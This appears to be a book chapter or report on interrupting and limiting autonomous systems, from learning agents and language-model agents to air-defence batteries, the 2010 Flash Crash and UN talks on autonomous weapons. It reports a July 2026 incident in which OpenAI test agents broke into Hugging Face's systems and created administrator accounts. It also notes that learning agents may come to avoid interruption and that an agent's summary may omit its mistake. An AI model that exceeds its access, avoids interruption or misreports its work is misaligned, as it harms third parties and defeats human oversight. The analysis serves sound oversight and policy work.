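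El Mhamdi and colleagues note that faster schedules for θ may work in practice, because the slow ones allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step. Their proofs apply to agents that store a separate estimate for each situation in a table. Drones would more likely use neural networks, which may fit too closely to the situations that interruptions produce. The researchers suggest training more often on observations from long uninterrupted periods, but they did not test this.

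For armed drones, the simplest protection is to stop training the policy before deployment. The policy then can't learn from interruptions during a mission, though it also can't adapt to new enemy tactics. Engineers can still label the recorded interruptions, use them in later training, and test the new policy before anyone flies it.

| | Scripted system | Trained agent with a fixed policy | Agent that is still learning |
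|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High where programmers wrote a rule; a missing rule may mean no response | A scripted layer can make the stop predictable, but not what follows a restart | As for a fixed policy, but the response can also change over time |
| Restart | Needs current data and a clean-up of half-done actions | May begin in an unfamiliar situation, with an outdated memory or plan | Has the same problems, and the agent may have learned to avoid the task |
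| Testing | Engineers can check every listed combination of state and command | Engineers can test only a sample of pauses and situations | Engineers must also test how interruptions affect learning, and repeat tests as the policy changes |
| After-effects | Remain in stored data and the physical world | May also remain in the agent's memory | Can become part of the policy and affect other learners |

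## Interrupting language-model agents in the middle of a task

A language-model agent has a trained part and a scripted part. The trained part is a large language model, a neural network that produces text in small pieces called tokens. The scripted part is a program that carries out the actions the model requests, such as changing a file or sending a message. Suppose the headquarters in the drone example uses such an agent to plan the attack on the radar station. The agent works in a loop:

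1. The program gives the model its context, meaning the order, the agent's earlier steps and their results.
2. The model writes some reasoning and requests an action, such as "save this route".
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the context.
4. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

An officer can interrupt the loop with a stop button or a message. The button makes the program cut off the model's output and carry out no further requests. A message such as "avoid the northern valley" is added to the model's context, and its effect depends on how the model responds. Typing "stop" as a message is therefore less reliable than pressing the button. It may also be slower, because the model typically won't read a message sent during a 40-second map search until the search ends.

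### Stopping and undoing

Neither kind of interruption reverses what the agent has already done. If the officer presses the button halfway through the planning, she might find this:

| What the agent has done | After the stop | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the shared route file | The new route stays in the file | Restore the saved copy |
| Asked another unit to clear the airspace | The unit keeps preparing | Send a cancellation and wait for confirmation |
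| Started a process that updates the route file every minute | The process keeps running | End the process |

After stopping the agent, the user has to end the process before she restores the file, or the process will overwrite the restored route within a minute. Restoring the file also erases any correct changes her colleagues have made since the last save. To do all this, she needs a list of the agent's actions. The program's own log is a safer source than the agent's summary, which may leave out the mistake that made her stop it.

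An agent can take many actions before someone interrupts it. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a civilian coding agent, and counted 761 million model calls, or about 59 per session, with nearly one action per call. Many actions only read files and need no undoing. In a 2026 study of agents in civilian use, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. If irreversible actions occurred independently at that rate, a run of 59 actions would have a 38 per cent chance of including at least one. In practice, they probably cluster in certain tasks, such as writing to customers.

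### Cutting the reasoning short

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, so people can interrupt before the agent has acted. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such interruptions on mathematics and programming problems, using five families of models, including Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Magistral. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because companies that sell access to closed models don't let outsiders intervene in the reasoning.

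The researchers first let a model finish reasoning and measured how long its reasoning was. They then cut the same reasoning off at points between 10 and 90 per cent of that length and applied one of three interruptions: a hard stop, a request to hurry, or new information about the problem.

For the hard stop, Wu and colleagues closed the reasoning section and made the model answer. Later stops generally gave more accurate answers, so unfinished reasoning still helped. But on harder problems, an early stop could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual, because the model kept reasoning inside it. They call this "reasoning leakage". When they forced a model to start writing code at once, it often continued its reasoning in the comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. An officer who demands an immediate plan might therefore wait much longer than she expects. The program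 could enforce a time limit, but that might cut the plan off in the middle.

A request to answer faster did little harm on easy problems. On harder ones it lowered accuracy by up to 30 per cent, mostly because models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this "panic", and counted it whenever a model ended its reasoning after using less than 1 per cent of the space it had left. The term describes a pattern in the output and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. When the request came near the end, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens responding to it.

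Prompting a model to reason briefly from the start doesn't prevent "panic" when it is later asked to hurry. Wu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 on competition mathematics, asking it to hurry 30 per cent of the way through. The panic rate was 13.1 per cent when the model had been prompted to reason briefly, compared with 3.8 per cent when it reasoned normally.

New information caused the largest losses in accuracy. The researchers put an error into each mathematics problem, such as a wrong number, and corrected it while the model was reasoning. In programming problems, they held back or changed details such as the range of a variable. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the update came late. When the update came 30 per cent of the way through, about 80 per cent of the resulting errors involved "self-doubt", in which the model questioned the correction and continued with the original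 problem.

Performance improved when the researchers followed the update with a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that the user had sent the update and that the model had verified this. This removed the loss completely on the easier mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder ones, but Qwen3 remained fragile in programming. With the added sentences, GPT-OSS solved programming problems about equally well whenever the update came, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110 per cent of the original length. Starting again after an interruption at the 90 per cent point would bring the total to about 190 per cent.

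In war, some doubt about new orders is useful, because an enemy might send false ones. A model that believes any message marked as verified would follow false orders marked that way too. It would be safer for the scripted program to check the sender and add the confirmation only if the check succeeds. Wu and colleagues used only genuine, helpful updates, so their results don't show how the same models would respond to a forged order.

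### Changing the task halfway

An agent that has begun to act has to correct its earlier actions as well as its reasoning. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied this with 165 tasks on copies of civilian websites, including a map, an online shop and a discussion forum. They interrupted the agent after 60 per cent of the actions it had taken in an uninterrupted run, with one of three kinds of message:

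- An addition supplied a requirement that the first request had left out.
- A revision corrected a mistake in the first request.
- A retraction removed a requirement.

The final task was the same in all three versions, so the success rates can be compared. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts of successful runs.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
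| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.2 | 53.9 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.7 | 26.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21.8 | 17.6 | 19.4 |
| Average | 36.0 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Average if the message never came | 10.6 | 2.7 | 20.5 |

Revisions were the hardest on average, but by only 0.6 percentage points, or six runs out of 990. For the two strongest models, retractions were harder. The difference is much clearer in the bottom row, where agents never received the message. Missing a revision did the most harm, because the agent then almost always failed. An agent that missed a retraction still succeeded about a fifth of the time, since a result that meets an unnecessary requirement can be correct anyway.

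Some messages did harm. When agents received a message, they failed about one in five of the tasks they completed without one. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of this, because the same model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time.

Zou and colleagues compared interrupted agents with agents that never received the missing information, but not with agents that had the complete request from the start. We therefore can't tell how many of the failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the task.

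Agents that recovered usually did so quickly. Success rates rose steeply over the first ten actions after the message and then levelled off. Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one, but Opus wrote 8 per cent more text and Haiku 44 per cent more, which takes time and money. Much of the extra text came from runs that failed with or without the message, so prolonged replanning may be a sign that the agent won't recover.

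It is unclear whether early or late messages work better. Opus succeeded in 57 per cent of tasks when an addition came after 80 per cent of the actions, and in 47 per cent when it came after 20 per cent. Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models can reuse their earlier work, while smaller ones keep relying on outdated assumptions. But Sonnet, also a large model, did slightly worse with late messages, and the paper's table repeats several rows of figures under different models' names.

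In another test, the first request needed three changes, which arrived in separate messages. Four of the six models did worse than with any single change. Opus fell to 42 per cent. The agents had more errors to correct in this test, so the number of messages may not be the cause.

An agent can accept a change without carrying it out. In one failure, a user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong journey. A successful agent updated the form and recalculated the route. Similarly, a planning agent might confirm a new assembly point while its fuel request still names the old one. The officer should check the request itself, because the agent's confirmation shows only that it received the message.

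### How often people interrupt coding agents

In these experiments, the researchers decided when to interrupt. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) shows what people do by choice, using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one instruction. In another 45.7 per cent, they waited for the agent to finish and then objected, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. Objecting afterwards is fine for code that nobody has used yet, but too late for an order that a unit has already carried out.

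The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, although users often change or add to their requests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified tasks up front and refined them as they went. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that they stepped in mainly when an agent strayed from the purpose or scope of the task, while fewer did so because it was about to change files. A military supervisor who stepped in for the same reasons would catch a plan that had drifted from the order, but might overlook an irreversible step in a plan that looked right.

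Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it more often than new users did, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can let it approve its own actions. New users did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

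Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used here, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience. This seems plausible, but the higher rate doesn't prove that experienced users supervise better. They may give the agent longer or harder tasks. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 18, interrupting 5 and 9 per cent of turns respectively both amount to one interruption per 200 actions. People who dislike supervising agents may also give up early, so the experienced users may differ from the new ones in more than experience.

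People interrupt agents for different reasons than they would interrupt an operation in an emergency. According to Anthropic, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow or was doing too much. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, long enough for the ten-second intervention in the earlier example if the user was watching. But one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen closely for that long.

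### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

A case from July 2026 shows how long an intervention can take when nobody realises that one is needed. During an internal test, agents run by the AI company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives these dates:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
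| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, stops the test and begins containment |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its agents' role |
| 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the models involved |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, which it has since found |

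The alert came eight days after the attack began, and OpenAI stopped the test about a day later. A faster stop command would have saved hours at most. By then the attack on Hugging Face had already ended. Hugging Face stopped it two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The Record reports that Hugging Face did so without knowing who was responsible. Similarly, the last version ran until 29 July because staff hadn't found it.

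Problems with detection explain only part of the slow response. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already flagged activity from the same kind of test. Staff investigated, and those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. So at least one chance to intervene passed because people misjudged what they saw. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

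The dates of the response come mainly from OpenAI itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes a multi-day attack but doesn't cover the response. Redwood Research gives its period as 26 June to 13 July, which ends before Hugging Face's disclosure.

Undoing the effects was a separate job. On 20 July alone, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. They also had to contact other companies because some effects were outside OpenAI's control. Clean-up cannot make private information secret again after somebody has copied it.

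### Military planning agents

None of these studies tested a military planning agent. The US Army and DARPA helped fund Wu and colleagues' work, but it used only mathematics and programming problems. The web tasks are closer to military planning because the agent acts through forms and files, as a staff officer's software would. However, nobody was trying to deceive the agent, and failing a task had no consequences.

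These success rates are unlikely to carry over to military planning agents. They varied widely between models tested on the same tasks, and all six web agents used models from 2025. A planning agent might do better if its developers have trained it on changed orders, or worse because military plans have more interdependent parts.

The difference between stopping and undoing should also apply to any agent that acts through other systems, though how much it matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If an agent only offers options to a commander, stopping it leaves little to undo, except perhaps a mistaken idea it gave her. If it can send orders, stopping it partway could leave three units following the new plan and two following the old one. Finishing the change might then be safer than stopping, but the commander would first need to know which orders had gone out.

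Experimenters could test this in a command exercise by interrupting the agent at random points, counting the orders, bookings and processes still in effect a minute later, and timing how long the staff took to reverse them. For comparison, some agents should be given the final order from the start. The web study had no such comparison group.

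## Limits set in advance for operations too fast to interrupt

A staff may have several minutes to withdraw a planning agent's mistaken order, because units need time to carry it out. An air-defence crew has much less time. If a missile reaches the wrong aircraft six seconds after launch and the crew needs ten seconds to intervene, nobody can save that aircraft. But the crew's superiors can decide in advance how many missiles the battery may fire before it has to stop.

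### The damage before somebody regains control

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes two ways people control an autonomous system. They predict what it will do, so that they use it only where it works, and they correct it when it goes wrong. When correction comes too late, control depends entirely on prediction, which gets harder as software grows. Scharre reports that rigorously tested software still has 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. At those rates, the aircraft would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably never matter.

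Since testing can't remove every fault, Scharre also asks how bad a failure could get. He calls this the damage potential: the damage a failing system could do before a human operator can correct it. It depends on the hazard of the task, the time until correction, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board and the weapon's reach. Scharre lists these factors in words. For a system that keeps making the same mistake, the simplest formula is

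D = r · h · t

where r is the number of actions per second, h is the harm per wrong action and t is the intervention time in seconds. Limits set in advance put a ceiling on this:

D ≤ h · min(r·t, r·L, m, k)

Here L is the number of seconds that automatic fire may last, m is the number of shots allowed, and k is the number of things in the permitted area that the weapon could wrongly hit. Only the smallest of the four terms counts.

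A hypothetical battery carries 16 missiles and launches one every two seconds. A fault makes it treat friendly aircraft, each with four people on board, as enemy missiles.

| Arrangement | Aircraft hit at most | Deaths at most |
|---|---|---|
| The crew regains control after 10 seconds | 5 | 20 |
| Nobody intervenes | 16 | 64 |
| Nobody intervenes, but automatic fire ends after 8 seconds | 4 | 16 |
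| Nobody intervenes, but each approval covers 3 launches | 3 | 12 |
| Nobody intervenes, but the permitted area holds only 2 aircraft | 2 | 8 |
| Six batteries have the same fault, and each crew needs 10 seconds | 30 | 120 |

The limits work even if the crew is asleep or the radio link is down. Cutting the crew's intervention time from ten seconds to eight would save only one aircraft.

The last row matters because identical systems tend to share their faults. Scharre recommends adding up the potential damage from all weapons of one type operating at the same time. He also describes eight F-22 fighters whose computers failed when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. He uses the case to show that testing can miss how a system interacts with its environment, but it also shows that one fault can affect a whole group of identical machines.

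An area limit should cover where a missile can search as well as where the battery may aim. The Patriot missile that hit the F-18 in 2003 found the aircraft with its own seeker. The harm per action can also outweigh everything else in the formula. Three missiles fired at airliners carrying 150 people each would kill 450, seven times the deaths from firing the whole magazine in the table, so keeping automatic fire away from airline routes may matter more than reducing the number of launches. If hitting one foreign aircraft could start a war, no launch limit above zero would keep the possible damage small.

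A human who approves each engagement also reduces the potential damage but does not eliminate it. Scharre points out that the operator may notice a failure only after it has happened, though she can then prevent the next one.

### What a limit costs the defence

A limit that restrains a faulty battery also restrains a working one. Suppose ten enemy missiles come into range two seconds apart, the battery has one chance to hit each, and every interceptor works. The battery requests a new approval when it fires the first shot of each batch, and the crew takes ten seconds to grant it. With three launches per approval, the battery stops the first three missiles, lets two through while it waits, stops three more and lets the last two through, for a total of four.

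With five launches per approval, none do, because the new approval arrives just as the old one runs out. Five is r·t, the number of launches in one intervention time. This limit doesn't weaken the defence while the crew is paying attention, and it stops the battery after five shots if they aren't. A lower limit gives more protection against the machine but less against the enemy.

In practice the crew would sometimes take 15 seconds instead of ten, so the limit would need some slack. They would also approve the second batch knowing the results of only the first few shots. If they start approving out of habit, the limit loses most of its value.

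### The five-second halt of 6 May 2010

Financial exchanges have used automatic pauses for years because their computers, too, act before anyone can intervene. The best-known pause lasted five seconds during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed in their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

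At 2.32 p.m., a large fund began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund had set its program to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other programs were soon trading the contracts rapidly with one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

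The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28. The exchange's software then halted trading in it, because the next automatic sell orders would have set off a cascade of further falls. When trading resumed five seconds later, selling pressure had eased and more buyers had appeared. The price steadied and soon began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

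The five-second halt may have stopped the crash in the E-Mini, but we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without it. The halt also covered only one market. A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2.45, and between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had stood at 2.40.

The exchange could stop buyers and sellers at the same instant, whereas a commander can stop only her own side. An enemy missile flying at 800 metres a second covers four kilometres during a five-second pause. The market also had people waiting to buy once the price looked low enough, and their return ended the fall. Nothing similar pushes a battle back towards where it was. A pause makes more sense for an attack on a bridge, because the target won't move during the pause.

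#### Behaviour near the limit

People who know where a limit lies may act differently as they approach it. In a 1994 model, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders who fear being shut out by a trading halt may sell earlier, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues found in 2003 that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in a 2007 study of the Spanish stock exchange, where a price that reaches its limit triggers a short auction instead of a long closure.

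China's experience was worse. From January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in the main share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January, the index reached the second limit within a couple of minutes of reopening after the first halt. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Fear of being locked in would explain the rapid selling well, but so would ordinary bad news that traders had 15 minutes to consider.

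In war, an enemy might push a system to its limit on purpose. If the enemy learns that a battery pauses after five launches, five cheap decoys will create an opening for a sixth missile. Keeping the number secret helps only until the enemy has watched the battery fire a few times. Asking for renewal before the battery reaches the limit, as in the example above, is probably better protection.

### Instructions written beforehand

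Numerical limits restrict how much a weapon does, but someone must also decide what it should do within them. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for this purpose. The model comes from medicine, where patients write down which treatments they want in case they can no longer decide. Commanders would likewise decide in advance what an autonomous system may do in an operation that runs too fast for them to follow, or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive.

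Devitt argues that training can't speed up careful reasoning much, even if it can speed up quick reactions, so the deliberation has to happen before the operation. People with the authority to decide would work with the system in trials and exercises, and consult experts. They would watch simulations of fast operations slowed down, to go through each decision, and of slow operations speeded up. The resulting directive would work like a contract, so that after an incident investigators could compare what the weapon did with what its commanders had authorised.

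The medical comparison is useful but limited. A patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a commander accepts them on behalf of people who have no say. An adversary could also study the directive and exploit gaps in it, which an illness can't do. Devitt describes a method but doesn't specify what any particular directive should allow. She leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

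Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase in *Meaningful Human Command*, which builds on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. Commanders tell subordinates the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, then leave the method to them. Hepworth and colleagues find the more common term "meaningful human control" too limiting because they think it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. As robots become more capable, the human's role would move from controlling each action to stating the intent and constraints.

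The obvious objection to both proposals is that nobody can foresee every case. Suppose a directive permits drones to attack vehicles towing radar equipment in a two-kilometre square between 2 and 3 a.m. At 2.30, a family flees through the square on a tractor with a satellite dish on its trailer. A lieutenant with the same order would probably see that it wasn't meant to cover the family. Mission command relies on that kind of judgement, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to the question of whether machines can meet several of its principles. Scharre writes that autonomous systems can't step outside their instructions and use common sense.

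A rule to hold fire when confidence is low would help only if the machine's confidence were low in the cases it was likely to get wrong. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in patterns that look like static to a person. Newer networks are much better at ordinary images, but a confidence threshold is still weak protection in cases missing from the training data.

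A short expiry time reduces the risk that circumstances will change while a directive is in force, though it doesn't help if the directive was wrong from the start. If there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that civilians enter the square, the chance that they enter while the directive is in force is about 10 per cent if it lasts ten minutes and 70 per cent if it lasts two hours. Time limits therefore make a mistake less likely as well as less damaging.

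### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

The directive sets no limit in seconds or kilometres, so a commander who intends a six-hour search over a whole province can authorise one. It calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require that a person be able to stop every attack. A weapon that has lost its radio link can comply by breaking off the engagement itself, which for a missile in flight would mean destroying itself or turning away from the target.

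The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some defences, including supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles or ships from attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise. The exemption applies to systems that target objects such as missiles, not people. It makes sense because such defences have little time to respond, but Patriot's record shows that supervised defences can kill friendly crews.

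It is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed these rules in 2026, as its undersecretary Emil Michael urged in May. The time rule as written would not prevent the space-based interceptor he described, because a commander could intend a 90-second engagement with no further human input. But the senior review could delay the interceptor unless it qualified for an exemption.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement.

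GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) closely resembles Scharre's list. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through learning during the operation. States should also ensure that people can switch a weapon off "in a timely manner", that it can destroy or disable itself, or both.

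Because that sentence uses "and/or", a loitering drone that nobody can contact would meet the draft's standard if it destroyed itself after 20 minutes, whatever it attacked in the meantime. The draft also doesn't define "timely". If a battery fires every two seconds and its off switch takes ten seconds to work, it launches five missiles before it stops.

The paragraphs on human judgement and control were still in dispute in the last days of the talks. On 3 September 2026, the chair moved them to an informal evening session because delegations regarded them as a package, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair's revised paper still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep it.

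The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of that week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final report affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch doesn't list deactivation among the dropped references, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that some wording on it survived.

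Losing "predictability" is a problem for anyone relying on limits set in advance, because people who can't correct a weapon in time depend on knowing what it will do. The December draft contained a separate ban on using weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. If the final text keeps that ban, the ban will partly make up for the loss.

The report then went to the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia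 and Israel opposed the approach. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to open negotiations failed.

Instead, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. The move from discussing elements to drafting an instrument is some progress, but the same countries can block the result in 2028.

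### Whether a person must be able to stop every attack

Devitt reports that the ICRC has argued for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. The ICRC's main concern is that users of autonomous weapons can't reliably anticipate and limit the weapons' effects. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Yet the laws of war require that person to spare civilians and weigh the harm to them. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Austria told the other governments in September that humans must always remain in control.

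Some officers reach a similar conclusion for military reasons. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, said in 2017 that he was "an advocate of keeping that restriction", meaning the requirement that a human decide before lethal action. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* mentions the risk that autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops much faster than people could step in, which gives armed forces their own reason to keep a human safeguard.

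Critics of a general requirement for human approval argue that it would rule out defence against threats that arrive faster than people can decide. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, warned in 2016 that adversaries would accept fewer constraints and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it didn't do the same (Scharre 2018). His warning is a version of the claim that human approval loses wars and, like that claim, is weak outside close, fast defence.

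Some governments object to a fixed standard without rejecting human control altogether. Türkiye said that the experts' text should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. In September, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States would find it easy to comply with a standard that each defined for itself.

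The two sides may be closer on missile defence than their slogans suggest. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, but only to restrict the rest. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea could qualify if "timely intervention" means that the crew can stop it before it fires many more shots, provided its limits on area and ammunition were tight. It would not qualify if the crew must be able to save the first wrong target, because the gun has to fire before anyone can check. The December draft's "timely" allows either reading, and governments would have to choose between them in the next two years.
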